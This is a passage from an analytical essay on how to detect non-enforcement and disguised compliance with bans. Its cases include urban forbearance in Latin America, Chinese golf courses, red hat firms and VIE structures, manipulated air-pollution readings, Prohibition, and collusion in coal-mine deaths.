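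The main finding is better supported than these details. Officials in poor districts of Lima and Santiago acted against vendors much less than would be expected given their resources, and the contrast with Bogotá makes elections the most likely reason.

### Tracing where cases stop

Investigators often cannot find 89 comparable districts. An investigator with only one town can instead follow cases through the system and see where they stop. The figures below are for two invented towns, each of which has 200 coal-burning workshops and closes five.

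| Step | First town | Second town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workshops burning coal | 200 | 200 |
| Inspectors find the violation | 8 | 160 |
| The office opens a case | 7 | 150 |
| A court orders closure | 6 | 120 |
| The mayor carries out the order | 5 | 5 |

The first town rarely finds violations but acts on most of those it does find, so more inspectors might help. The second town has done nearly all the expensive work by the time the orders reach the mayor, who then carries out only one in 24. Unless closing a workshop is very costly, he is probably choosing not to act. Hiring more inspectors there would mostly add to the number of orders he doesn't carry out.

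Holland used this method to study squatters in Bogotá and Lima. In Bogotá, she used the water company's temporary connections to estimate the number of illegal land occupations, including those that officials had missed. Almost all squatters apply for a temporary connection, and since 2008 the company has not been allowed to refuse them on the basis of their legal status. It made 23,024 such connections in newly supplied areas between 2006 and 2011. She collected figures for the later steps, including how many demolition orders the mayors had signed and executed, from the city's monitoring agency and the district housing offices.

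Lima shows how hard it can be to tell from the steps whether officials are unable or unwilling to enforce a ban. No single institution was responsible for detecting new land invasions, and the city government did not monitor them. Court cases covering roughly 4,500 occupied plots were open, but such cases took five to ten years. By then, judges found it impractical to remove anyone and usually had the land negotiated in the squatters' favour. These facts suggest inability, but officials also reported 212 legal evictions from defence ministry land, a private mining concession and a site reserved for a wholesale market. Evictions that needed a local mayor's cooperation almost never went ahead.

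So the authorities could remove squatters when a powerful owner wanted the land and no district mayor opposed it. It is less clear why nobody was watching for new invasions. Perhaps the city had just never set up an office to do so, but politicians who would rather not evict squatters also have little reason to pay for finding them. When cases stop at the first step, detection, an investigator has to ask who decided how much to spend on it.

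The method also needs a baseline, because every legal system drops some cases for good reasons, such as poor evidence. In *Enforcement Process Tracing*, Bozçağa and Holland (2018) therefore compare what happens at each step with the statistical distribution they would expect if politicians were not interfering.

### Enforcing a rule in a way that defeats it

Politicians can also leave a rule in operation but undercut its purpose, which Bozçağa and Holland call dilution. In the invented town, the council might keep the ban on coal and fine anyone without a permit, but grant a permit to every workshop that asks. The inspector would then find few violations, and tracing cases as above would find none that were dropped.

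Their example is building permits in Turkey, where local elections took place at the end of March. They compared the change in permits from February to March in election years with the same change in other years. In the month of an election, municipalities issued about four extra permits each, roughly doubling the usual March number of about four.

This is good evidence that elections affected the permits, but not that the extra permits were improper. Some may have gone to sound buildings whose owners had been waiting for months. To show that officials were defeating the purpose of the rules, someone would have to inspect the buildings, or compare how many applications officials refused before and after the election.

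Dilution is easy to miss when a ban allows exemptions or licences. An investigator who suspects it should check how many applicants officials reject and why, as well as how many violators they punish.

### Officials who answer to their superiors

Holland's explanation depends on elections that politicians can lose. Local officials in China also leave many national rules unenforced, but their careers depend on their superiors in the Communist Party rather than on voters. *Selective policy implementation in rural China* (O'Brien and Li, 1999) examines how such officials decide which orders they can safely ignore.

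Part of their answer is that the officials one level up matter most. Under "one-level-down management", each level of government appoints and supervises the leaders of the level below. A township leader's promotion therefore depends on the county, whatever Beijing has ordered. Under a responsibility system, he signs up to targets and the county assesses whether he meets them.

Some orders are much easier to turn into targets than others. A county could count the taxes a township collected, the births in its villages and the cremations. It was much harder to measure whether officials overcharged or bullied villagers, although central policy forbade both. As a result, O'Brien and Li found, local officials pressed villagers to pay their taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, but disregarded the rules that protected villagers from officials. Overcharging or bullying villagers must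 sometimes have been the quickest way to meet a target.

The end of Mao-era mass campaigns removed another check on local officials. Villagers could still protest by citing the central policies that their local leaders were breaking, a tactic that O'Brien and Li call "rightful resistance". The examples are dated, since China abolished its agricultural tax in 2006 and later its one-child policy. But the same mechanism could appear in any organisation that promotes people for meeting targets.

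This differs from forbearance. Holland points out that writers on selective implementation usually have in mind bureaucrats with limited resources who must decide which policies come first. She uses forbearance to describe politicians who have the resources to enforce a law but hold back. It can also mean enforcing the same law against some people and not others. If officials neglect a ban because they have other targets to meet, making the ban a target may help, but it would not stop a mayor from holding back to win the offenders' votes.

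### When the supervisor helps to hide the failure

O'Brien and Li's account suggests that Beijing could fix the problem by turning its bans into measurable targets and sending inspectors to check. This may not work because, as the sociologist Zhou Xueguang observed in 2010, local governments in China often collude with their immediate supervisors to get through inspections from higher up.

Supervisors collude with the officials they oversee because they are under inspection too. If a provincial team finds that a township has missed its targets, the county that was supposed to supervise the township also looks bad. The county therefore has an interest in warning the township that inspectors are coming and helping it prepare its files. Zhou thought that collusion had become a routine and widely accepted way for officials to cope with uniform orders that did not fit local conditions, rather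 than the work of a few dishonest people.

Heavier penalties can therefore make reports less accurate. Suppose a county leader loses his chance of promotion if inspectors find more than ten coal-burning workshops in his townships. He can close the workshops, which means losing money and jobs, or make sure that inspectors don't see them. The harsher the penalty, the more effort he will put into whichever is easier. Strong incentives improve enforcement only if hiding the violations is harder than stopping them.

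Zhou's account would also explain the warnings that reached the CFC-11 factory in Hebei, but a single inspector with a friend there could also have passed them on.

### Does the centre want its own ban enforced?

Both accounts assume that Beijing wants its orders carried out and that local officials get in the way. The political scientist Vivian Zhan argued in 2026 that Beijing itself wants its orders enforced selectively. If she is right, non-enforcement can be part of how the system is meant to work.

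A central government might gain from a strict national ban that is leniently enforced. The ban satisfies the people who want the activity to stop, while lenient enforcement lets poorer regions keep the income. The central government can also later punish a particular official for something it had ignored for years. On this view, it does not want local officials to enforce every order strictly.

A central government that is too weak to control its local officials can look the same from outside as one that is content with what they are doing. How it responds once it knows about the violations is a better clue. If it wanted the ban enforced, it should punish the officials responsible and undo what they allowed, at least when it has the means to. If it only wanted the option of enforcing the ban, we would expect a few conspicuous punishments and a quiet settlement with everyone else. China's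 ban on new golf courses allows a rough test.

### China's forbidden golf courses

In January 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered a halt to the building of golf courses, which were using up farmland and water. The country had about 170 courses at the time. When the central government reviewed the industry in the following decade, it counted 683.

Ignorance cannot have been the main reason officials did not enforce the ban. An 18-hole golf course usually covers at least 50 hectares, takes many months to build and is easy to recognise in a satellite image. Developers got round the ban by registering their projects as something else, such as parks or sports centres. Local officials who approved a "sports centre" had a document to show to a higher office, but they could hardly have mistaken what was being built.

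Local governments in China had good financial reasons to approve golf estates. Urban land belongs to the state, and local governments raise much of their money by selling developers the right to use it. They could take farmland from villagers, pay compensation based largely on its farm output, and sell it for building at a far higher price. A golf course raised the price of the surrounding villas, and therefore of the land under them. All land sales nationally brought in about 4 trillion yuan in 2013, before deducting compensation. Golf estates accounted for only a small part of this, but one large estate could matter a great deal to a county's finances.

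Counties therefore had much more to lose than to gain by enforcing the ban. A county that stopped a golf course gave up the land sale and the jobs and taxes that would have followed, and got little in return unless its superiors cared about the ban. Those superiors were also judged on economic growth.

The central government began a review in 2011 and announced the outcome in January 2017. It closed 111 courses, for reasons such as taking farmland, using groundwater improperly or building in nature reserves, and imposed lesser measures on another 65. It let most of the rest stay open, and they became legal.

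Accounts differ on whether the number of golf courses tripled or quadrupled under the ban, largely because the counts were made at different dates. The figure of 683, about four times the number in 2004, includes courses that the review later closed. Subtracting the 111 closures and the other 65 leaves 507, three times the number in 2004. The fourfold increase is the better measure of how widely people ignored the ban, and the threefold increase is the better measure of how many courses survived it.

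If all the original courses were still there, developers had added about 513 after the ban. Even if all 111 closed courses were among these, nearly four in five of the new courses escaped closure. A developer who broke the ban in 2005 would have been right to expect the course to stay open.

The case fits O'Brien and Li's account only partly. Golf courses are easy to count, so their number could have been a good target, but nobody's promotion seems to have depended on it. Growth and revenue, by contrast, were both easy to measure and important to officials' superiors. For officials to enforce a rule, compliance therefore has to be measurable and has to affect how they are assessed.

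The centre legalised most of what it had forbidden, which gives Zhan's view some support, but the 2017 decision is weak evidence of what the State Council wanted in 2004. By 2017 the courses existed, the villas had owners, and restoring hundreds of sites to farmland would have been very expensive. A government that had sincerely wanted the ban to work might have made the same choice. It would help to know how many of the officials who approved the courses were later denied promotion because of it, since the centre could easily have done that.

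### American Prohibition

Local officials in China had to pretend the courses were something else. In the United States in the 1920s, some states openly declined to help enforce a ban written into the Constitution.

The Eighteenth Amendment, which took effect in January 1920, forbade making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. It gave the federal government and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban. Congress passed its own enforcement law, the Volstead Act, but initially provided for only about 1,500 agents for a country of 106 million people. It was counting on the states, which had most of the country's police and criminal courts.

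The states had the power to enforce the amendment, but Congress could not make them use it. Maryland never passed an enforcement law. New York passed one in 1921 and repealed it two years later, and voters in Montana and Wisconsin repealed their states' laws before the decade ended. Selling whisky in New York was still a federal crime after the repeal, much as selling cannabis there is today, but it was no longer a crime under state law.

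The cause of the enforcement gap therefore depends on which government one considers. Federal agents were unable to police New York's bars. The state was able to but chose not to because many of its voters liked to drink and resented the ban, a reason Holland would recognise. A state that repeals its own law goes further than forbearance, because its police can't start enforcing that law again when the public mood changes. Congress also had a choice, because it could have paid for many more agents but did not.

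There are no reliable sales figures for an illegal trade, so in 1991 the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated how much Americans drank under Prohibition from the effects of drinking: deaths from liver cirrhosis, deaths from alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They worked out how each of these had moved with alcohol consumption in years with official statistics, then used that relationship to estimate consumption in the years without them.

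Drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to about 60 or 70 per cent over the next several years. It stayed at about that level immediately after the ban ended in 1933, and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

Each of the four measures is flawed. Cirrhosis usually takes years to develop, so deaths from it lag behind changes in drinking. Bootleg liquor was sometimes poisonous, so deaths from alcohol could rise even if people drank less. Arrests for drunkenness depend on how strict the police are, which may have changed. The measures are flawed for different reasons, though, and the rise during the 1920s is too large to dismiss easily.

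The ban's share of the initial fall is harder to estimate. Drinking was already declining before 1920, when many states had their own bans and the government had restricted brewing during the First World War. The lack of a jump in 1933 may mean that the ban was no longer preventing much drinking by then, but it may also reflect the Depression, which left many people with little money to spend on alcohol.

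## Recognising compliance that exists only on paper

During Prohibition, Americans could also get whisky through a doctor. The Volstead Act allowed doctors to prescribe alcohol and pharmacists to sell it, so a healthy man with a prescription had paperwork that would satisfy the police. Anyone who measured the gap between the law and actual drinking by counting illegal bars would have missed people like him.

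Disguised compliance makes an enforcement gap look smaller than it is. It takes three main forms:

- **A false category.** Violators register the activity as something else, as Chinese developers did when they called golf courses parks.
- **A lawful structure with a forbidden effect.** Violators combine steps that are each legal to get the result that the ban's authors wanted to prevent.
- **False or selective readings.** The activity goes on, but someone alters the measurements that officials judge it by, or arranges for them to be taken at a good moment.

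A false category involves a lie about a fact that an investigator can check, but a lawful structure may involve no lie, and selective readings may all be accurate.

### Private firms in red hats

In the early 1980s, China let individuals run small household businesses but not hire more than seven people. The limit came from an example in Marx's *Capital*, in which an employer with eight workers is on his way to becoming a capitalist. An entrepreneur whose workshop needed 20 people could not legally register it as his own. Many therefore registered their businesses as collective enterprises, a practice known as wearing a red hat. Collective enterprises could hire freely, and in law they belonged to a village, a neighbourhood or a group of workers.

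To get a red hat, an entrepreneur needed a sponsor, either a township government or a state-owned company, that would lend its name for a management fee. The entrepreneur put up the money, ran the firm and kept most of the profit. He could also get bank loans, land and tax concessions more easily, because collectives received preference. Local officials got the fee, more tax revenue and jobs, and higher output to report to their superiors, all of which they would have lost by enforcing the limit.

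*Adaptive Informal Institutions and Endogenous Institutional Change in China* (2006), by the political scientist Kellee Tsai, explains how such a practice can change the law. Local people who find a formal rule too restrictive devise a way round it. If it works, others copy it, and after enough repetition it becomes what Tsai calls an adaptive informal institution. Its success may then persuade national leaders to reform the rule. *China's Informal Institutions*, an article on private firms in the city of Wenzhou that draws on Tsai's work, adds that both entrepreneurs and local officials used these practices because they wanted private business to grow.

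The law did change in roughly this order. In 1984 Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, advised leaving alone a well-known seller of melon seeds who employed far more than seven people. In 1988 a constitutional amendment recognised private enterprises, and new regulations defined them as firms with eight or more employees. Many owners still kept their red hats, because private firms faced discrimination and the political mood turned against them after 1989. The central government told firms to take the hats off in 1998. The Communist Party began admitting private entrepreneurs a few years later, and in 2004 a constitutional amendment added protection for private property.

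These dates fit Tsai's account, but they can't prove that red hat firms caused the reforms. China's leaders had other reasons to want private employers, such as the large number of young people without work. Her account is most persuasive when it argues that legalisation seemed safe by 1988 because the firms already existed and leaders could see what they did.

Economists widely credit this tolerance with helping China's growth. Strict enforcement would have kept many successful firms at the size of a family workshop. So showing that a ban doesn't constrain behaviour in practice doesn't establish that it should be enforced.

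The disguise was risky for the owners, though. On paper the firm belonged to the collective, so a sponsor could claim it once it became valuable, and an owner who withdrew his own profits might be charged with embezzlement. The disguise also distorted official statistics, which included these firms in the collective sector. To identify a red hat firm, an investigator had to ask who had put up the capital, who took the profits and who could decide to sell.

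### Ownership by contract

A red hat firm's registration was false, but the papers of a variable interest entity (VIE) are generally true. Companies that use a VIE describe it in the prospectus they give investors.

China restricts or forbids foreign ownership in some industries, including parts of the internet and the media. Foreigners have still invested in Chinese internet companies since 2000, when the web portal Sina used a variable interest entity (VIE) to list its shares in the United States. Alibaba and Tencent later used VIEs to list abroad, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026).

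The founders first set up a company in a place such as the Cayman Islands to sell shares to foreign investors. This company owns a subsidiary in China, usually through another company in Hong Kong. The subsidiary is openly foreign-owned, so it stays out of the restricted industry and offers something like software or consulting. A separate operating company holds the restricted licence and runs the website. Its shareholders are all Chinese and are often the founders themselves.

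Contracts then tie the operating company to the foreign-owned subsidiary. Zeng and Bai (2012), of the law firm King & Wood, describe most of the contracts in the table.

| Contract | What it provides | What it stands in for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service agreement | The operating company pays the subsidiary fees that absorb most of its profit | Dividends |
| Asset licence | The operating company pays royalties for intellectual property and other assets | Dividends |
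| Proxy | The Chinese shareholders let the subsidiary use their votes and other rights | A shareholder's vote |
| Call option | The subsidiary can buy their shares at the lowest price Chinese law permits | The power to replace an owner |
| Share pledge | The Chinese shareholders put up their shares as security for keeping to the other contracts | Protection if an owner refuses to cooperate |

Suppose the operating company earns 100 million yuan and pays 95 million of it to the subsidiary in fees and royalties. An American fund that owns 40 per cent of the Cayman company then has an indirect claim on 38 million yuan, before tax and other costs, even though it owns no shares in the company with the licence.

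The term "variable-interest entity" comes from an American accounting standard. As Winston & Strawn's *Understanding China's Variable-Interest Entities* (2021) explains, a business must include in its accounts any entity it controls by means other than shares. The Cayman company therefore reports the operating company's revenue as its own. It can truthfully tell American investors that it controls the business and tell Chinese officials that no foreigner owns a share in it.

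Control by contract is weaker than ownership. In 2011 it emerged that Alibaba had given up control of the payment service Alipay to a Chinese company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma said Chinese licensing rules made this necessary. Yahoo, a large shareholder in Alibaba, said nobody had asked for its approval. An investor who wants to enforce a VIE contract must usually persuade a Chinese court or arbitrator to uphold an arrangement designed to get round a Chinese restriction. Until 2021, Chinese contract law expressly voided any contract that used a lawful form to conceal an illegal purpose.

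### Two decades of silence, then a filing rule

For about 20 years, Chinese regulators gave no general answer on whether VIEs were legal, though the online games regulator prohibited foreign investment through contractual control, and arbitrators held a VIE in that industry illegal on this ground. In a 2015 case about the sale of a private school business, the Supreme People's Court upheld the investment agreement but gave no direct opinion on the VIE behind it, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's regulations on variable interest entity structure and recent developments*. A draft law published that year would have treated contractual control as foreign investment, but the law passed in 2019 didn't mention it.

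The legal scholars Robin Hui Huang, Youlu Yi and Sunny Xiyuan Li think the silence was deliberate. Their abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Huang, Yi & Li on the Legality of the VIE Structure* (2026), calls it "strategic ambiguity", a way to protect national security without stopping Chinese companies from raising money abroad. They also mention causes including rivalry between interest groups and officials who profit from the uncertainty. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, because silence looks the same whether a government has chosen it or its agencies cannot agree. But ignorance can't be the explanation, since every prospectus describes the structure, and this was much closer to forbearance than to inability.

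A government can withdraw its tolerance, and China has been doing so in stages. Ropes & Gray's *China Puts VIE-Structured Overseas Listings Under Regulatory Spotlight* (2022) describes draft rules, published by the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) on 24 December 2021, that would require companies to file with it before listing abroad. VIEs could list if they registered and met the compliance rules, which Ren and Feng took as tacit approval in *China's new VIE rule eases concerns about overseas IPOs*. According to Winston & Strawn's *China's 2021 Negative List Increases Risks of VIE Investment*, the draft also defined control to include a material influence over a company's operations or finances through contracts. A regulator using that definition can identify control that the list of shareholders doesn't show.

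The final rules took effect on 31 March 2023. Mondaq's *红筹架构迎严监管* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes the CSRC as moving from accepting offshore structures by default to making each company justify its own. By April 2026 only 28 of about 470 approved offshore listings, or 6 per cent, had used VIEs, according to a summary in Caixin. The share may be low partly because fewer companies with VIEs applied.

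The pressure has since spread to "red-chip" companies generally, which are registered abroad but control businesses in China through shares or contracts. In March 2026 the CSRC said it had told some of them to unwind their structures, and the AI developer StepFun began to do so, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* cites unnamed sources who say the CSRC told law firms in November that red-chip companies established after the 2023 rules must move their legal home to China before they can list abroad. The article also reports six approvals of red-chip listings in Hong Kong so far in 2026, down from 50 in 2025.

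The CSRC has denied imposing a blanket ban on VIEs, and companies that have already listed have kept theirs. VIEs used to be a routine way to raise foreign money. No law has declared them illegal, but they are becoming almost useless to new companies for that purpose.

### Too few days just over the limit

Pollution limits, unlike outright bans, allow an activity up to a certain level. This gives violators the additional option of changing the measurement.

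From 2001 to 2010, China's central government judged cities partly by their number of "blue-sky days", on which an air pollution index stayed at or below 100. In the later part of that period, air quality was worth up to 20 points in a city's environmental assessment. A city with automated monitoring got nothing if fewer than 30 per cent of its days were blue-sky days and full marks above 85 per cent. In between, the formula was

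points = 20 × (share of blue-sky days − 0.30) / 0.55

Each additional blue-sky day therefore added about 0.1 points. A day counted only if its air pollution reading was 100 or lower, and the cities took the readings themselves.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs that cities had shifted readings across this line, using confidential daily figures for three pollutants in 113 cities. One of these, PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across), accounted for about 74 per cent of the days that missed the target. The study used each pollutant's concentration rather than the official index because the index formula can create jumps even in data that nobody has altered.

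Their method was a test that the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008. It compares how common readings are just above and just below the limit:

jump = ln(frequency just above) − ln(frequency just below)

If a city had 60 days in a narrow band below the limit and 40 in an equally narrow band above it, this simple version would give ln(40/60), or about −0.4. The actual test first fits a smooth curve to the readings on each side, to avoid counting an ordinary slope as a jump. It then checks whether the jump is larger than chance would explain.

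Ghanem and Zhang found a suspicious jump in PM10 readings in 61 cities, or 55 per cent of those tested. At the significance level they used, about six cities would have failed the test by chance even if all had reported honestly. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing failed, but Shanghai didn't. Only 23 per cent of cities had a suspicious jump for sulphur dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted and so gave officials less reason to cheat. When Ghanem and Zhang repeated the test at concentrations with no official significance, the jumps disappeared apart from a few unreliable results.

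Ghanem and Zhang accept that some cities closed factories when they were about to miss the target, and they don't count this as manipulation because the air really was cleaner. Closures would produce more days below the limit, but they probably wouldn't explain a sharp break exactly at it. Pollution also depends on the wind, so a city aiming just under the limit would sometimes end up just over it.

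The test shows how confident one can be that a city's data contain a jump, but not on how many days the city altered the data. *Turning a Blind Eye?* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2018) estimates that number by working out what the readings near the limit would have looked like without manipulation. It finds an average of about 8.5 days per city each year, or 3.1 per cent of reported blue-sky days. By the formula above, those days would be worth less than one point out of 20. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) puts the annual share in Beijing higher, at between 4 and 16.8 per cent.

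These estimates cover only readings that officials moved from just above the limit to below it. If a city took the same amount off every reading, there would be no jump to find. Five environmental officials in Xi'an used a similar method. Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police arrested them in 2016 for acts that included stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air monitors. Yarn filters the air on good and bad days alike, so McCrary's test could easily have missed it.

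False data can still be informative. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, by Chen, Jin and colleagues, found the same jump in 37 large cities, but also that the official index was significantly correlated with visibility and with satellite measurements of particles in the air. The count of blue-sky days was unreliable, but the index could still show whether one week had been much dirtier than another.

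### Cleaner air every sixth day

In the United States, Eric Zou found a pattern that does not depend on false readings. Many monitoring stations measure airborne particles by drawing air through a filter, which staff must collect and send to a laboratory. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets hundreds of stations do this only once every six days. According to the EPA's 1993 figures, running a station on this schedule cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA publishes the dates a year in advance.

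Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to find out what the air was like on the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much particles in the air dim the sunlight, for squares 10 kilometres across. Zou matched these measurements with 1,193 monitoring sites for 2001–2013 and estimated

log of particle level = a + b × (1 if the monitor is off, 0 if it is on) + other factors

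Here b, the gap between unmonitored and monitored days, was 1.6 per cent, with or without adjustments for weather and season. That is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Differences between days of the week can't explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on each day of the week equally often over 42 days.

A gap of 1.6 per cent can make a county that exceeds the limit appear to comply. Counties had to keep their average level of fine particles below 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Suppose the true level is 15.2 on unmonitored days and 14.96 on monitored ones, in line with Zou's gap. The county would report 14.96 and be counted as compliant, though its average over all six days would be about 15.16.

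The gap was also larger when it mattered more. It exceeded 7 per cent after months when a county's particle level had been above 15, and disappeared when recent air had been clean.

Zou checked the result in places where nobody had a reason to respond to the schedule. He found no gap around sites that monitored every day, or around sites that followed the six-day schedule for other pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, a gap of about 2.1 per cent disappeared after the closure. Pollution there rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the rest, so polluters had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than just moving it to other days.

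Local governments are the most likely organisers, because they face penalties if a county fails and they know its recent readings. Zou could observe one of their methods directly. Many issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air. Among 6,232 warnings, he found that officials were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. He estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of the warnings, so they can't explain much of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products, who usually have spare capacity and can easily shift production, but this is only a correlation.

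Officials can also influence the average by not measuring. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stopped recording when local governments forecast bad air. They found that the sampling rate at one monitor in Jersey City was 33 per cent lower on days with a pollution alert. The American acid rain programme removes the reason to do this by filling the gaps with the highest recent value when too many readings are missing, as Zou explained on Resources Radio.

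### Signs of disguised compliance, and how to test them

Someone assessing a different ban can look for similar signs. Each also has an innocent explanation, which the assessor should test before accusing anyone.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results bunch just inside a limit | People reduced the activity to stay within it | Compare the reports with a record that the violator doesn't control |
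| Activity differs when nobody is watching | Inspections coincide with something else, such as working hours | Vary the timing at random, and look at sites where observation is constant |
| The registered purpose doesn't fit the physical size | The register is out of date, or the owner built with room to grow | Work out what the stated purpose would need, and compare similar sites |

Bunching is easy to misread. Suppose the invented town exempts workshops that burn less than 10 tonnes of coal a year. Forty workshops report burning between 9 and 10 tonnes, and ten report between 10 and 11. If a workshop near the limit were equally likely to fall on either side, we would expect about 25 in each group, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 (√(50 × 0.5 × 0.5)). Forty is more than four standard deviations above that, so chance is a very poor explanation.

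It still doesn't follow that anyone lied. Ghanem and Zhang could treat a sharp break as suspicious because no mayor can control air quality precisely. A workshop owner can control his coal use precisely, and a careful one will stop at 9.9 tonnes. The assessor therefore needs the coal merchants' delivery records. If the 40 workshops reported 380 tonnes in total and the merchants delivered 390, the owners were probably honest, but if the merchants delivered 700, many owners lied.

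A difference between observed and unobserved activity is stronger evidence of evasion if the observation follows a schedule unrelated to the activity. The six-day cycle in Zou's study was almost ideal for this. Most inspectors go where they expect trouble, or visit only during office hours. If the town's inspector visits on weekdays and neighbours see smoke on Sundays, the owner may be hiding it, or he may be a baker who is busiest at weekends. A few unannounced Sunday visits would show what he burns. To find out whether he is avoiding the inspector, she could change her usual days and see whether the smoky days change too.

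Checking a site's physical size is most useful for detecting that it is registered under a false category. A storage shed needs only a few lights and a door wide enough for a van. If it has three chimneys and uses as much electricity as 50 houses, the assessor should ask what else it might be used for. The owner may have changed his business and forgotten to update the register, which he can show with invoices and the date of the change. Violators can also fake a site's size, for example by showing inspectors dummy servers in place of diverted AI chips, so it helps to measure what the site consumes as well as what it contains.

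In red hat firms and VIEs, the mismatch is between the registered owner and the person who receives the profits. Size doesn't reveal it, because a factory or a website looks the same whoever owns it. This mismatch can also be innocent, since companies routinely pay large fees to suppliers and lenders. An assessor can compare the fee with what an unrelated customer would pay for the same service, and check whether the person who receives it can also dismiss the managers or force a sale. For example, a supplier who takes 95 per cent of the profit and controls the votes is effectively the owner.

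Even a good sign of cheating will produce many false accusations if cheating is rare. Suppose 10 per cent of workshops cheat, and a sign appears at 80 per cent of those that cheat and 20 per cent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 workshops, 80 cheats and 180 honest firms will show the sign, so only 31 per cent of the workshops that show it are cheating. If a second sign is equally reliable, 64 cheats and 36 honest firms will show both, and the share rises to 64 per cent. This works only if the two signs don't share an innocent explanation. A workshop that has recently expanded might have an outdated registration and an unusual electricity bill for the same reason, so the second sign would add very little.

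## Establishing whether officials take part in the violation

A workshop that burns coal and passes every inspection may have fooled or bribed the inspector. An investigator needs to know which before relying on the inspector's reports.

In the simplest case, one official takes a bribe to ignore a violation. Her superiors still want the truth, so a second inspector from another office has a fair chance of finding it. A court may then punish the official, as a Chinese court punished Xiao Yi, a former city party secretary whose offences included backing a cryptocurrency mining firm.

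Sometimes a whole local government shelters the activity because it brings in taxes and jobs, even if no official takes a bribe. A second inspector from the same town doesn't help, because the mayor can tell both inspectors what to overlook. Inspectors need to answer to a government that doesn't share the income, and even then they may depend on local staff to show them around.

A national government can also break its own commitments in secret. Its inspectors may write accurate reports, but those reports go to the ministers who ordered the violation and can classify them. Evidence of the violation then has to come from foreigners or from insiders willing to talk.

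### Looking for collusion in mine deaths

Bribes leave few records, but more miners die in mines that skip safety measures, and deaths are harder to hide than payments. Economists have therefore looked for signs of collusion in Chinese accident figures. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) reports that at least 3,598 people died in China's coal mines in 2007. In the United States, which mined a little under half as much coal, 34 died. China had many safety rules by then, but China Labour Bulletin's *Bone and Blood* describes a "tangled web of collusion" between mine owners and local officials.

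Jia and Nie start from the bargain between a mine and an official. The mine can produce coal more cheaply if it cuts corners, for example by ignoring gas alarms, but it needs the official's permission. In simplified form, colluding pays for the official when

bribe + extra revenue > chance of an accident × chance that it comes out × value of his career

An official has more to gain when their government keeps more of the mine's revenue. The two sides of an illegal deal also have to trust each other, because neither can enforce it in court.

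In March 1998, Beijing handed 94 large state mines to the provinces, hoping to make them profitable. It took back safety supervision in February 2001. Jia and Nie compared death rates in 22 provinces in 1998–2000 with those in the years before and after, from 1995 to 2005. They couldn't observe trust, so they looked at where the vice-governor responsible for industrial safety was born. Someone who governs his home province has probably known its mine managers for longer. Their estimate works roughly like this:

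extra deaths = change in provinces with a native vice-governor − change in other provinces

Each "change" is the death rate under provincial control minus the rate under central control. The subtraction removes anything that affected all provinces equally, such as a national fall in coal prices.

The extra deaths came to about four per million tonnes of coal, compared with an average of 3.3 in 1998–2000. Jia and Nie describe this as a death rate about 100 per cent higher. An extreme figure from Zhejiang province in 1998 inflates the result somewhat. Without it, the difference was between 2.0 and 3.6 in each of the three years, and close to zero in the two years before and the two years after. This timing is the best evidence in the study. Across all provinces, provincial control added about 1.2 deaths per million tonnes, but the statistical support for this general effect is weak.

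These results could have other explanations. Faster digging might have made mines more dangerous, but death rates tended to be lower where production was higher. Provinces that had just taken over supervision may have lacked experienced staff, which could explain a general rise in death rates but not why provinces with native vice-governors did so much worse. Beijing might also have posted natives to provinces with dangerous mines, but Jia and Nie got a similar result when they compared death rates under the same vice-governor in different years. If natives are better at hiding deaths, the true difference is larger than the measured one.

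It is harder to tell bribery from local protection. From 1998 the mines paid their taxes to the provinces, and a vice-governor may have wanted to protect jobs in his home province without taking any money himself. The accident figures would look the same whether he was protecting jobs or taking bribes. Shi and Xi (2016), in *Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy*, found that deaths in mine disasters in a Chinese city tend to rise and fall with those in other cities of the same province, but not with those in neighbouring cities across the provincial border. They suggest a motive other than bribes or revenue. Officials in the same province compete with one another, so a mayor may care about mine safety only enough to avoid looking worse than his rivals.

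In the published version of the study, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, Jia and Nie (2017) are more careful about cause and say that decentralisation is "correlated with" higher death rates. Even a perfect estimate would not show that any particular vice-governor had colluded. That takes direct evidence, such as investigators found in Nandan county after a mine flood killed 81 people in July 2001. Local officials had helped the owner cover up the flood, and the head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years.

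### Companies run by former officials

In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) looked for the same problem in individual companies. They collected data on worker deaths from 2008 to 2013 at 276 listed Chinese companies in coal mining, chemicals, construction and other dangerous industries. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or a provincial or central official of at least that rank.

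Each year, 8.4 of every 100,000 workers died at connected companies, compared with 2.4 at the others. After allowing for differences such as size and industry, Fisman and Wang estimated that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times that of the others. The rate within a company also rose when a connected executive arrived and fell when one left, so the difference doesn't just reflect the kind of company that hires connected executives, such as former mayors.

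To see whether connections kept inspectors away, they searched newspapers for reports of major safety violations, using only companies whose connections had changed during the period.

| | Connected | Not connected |
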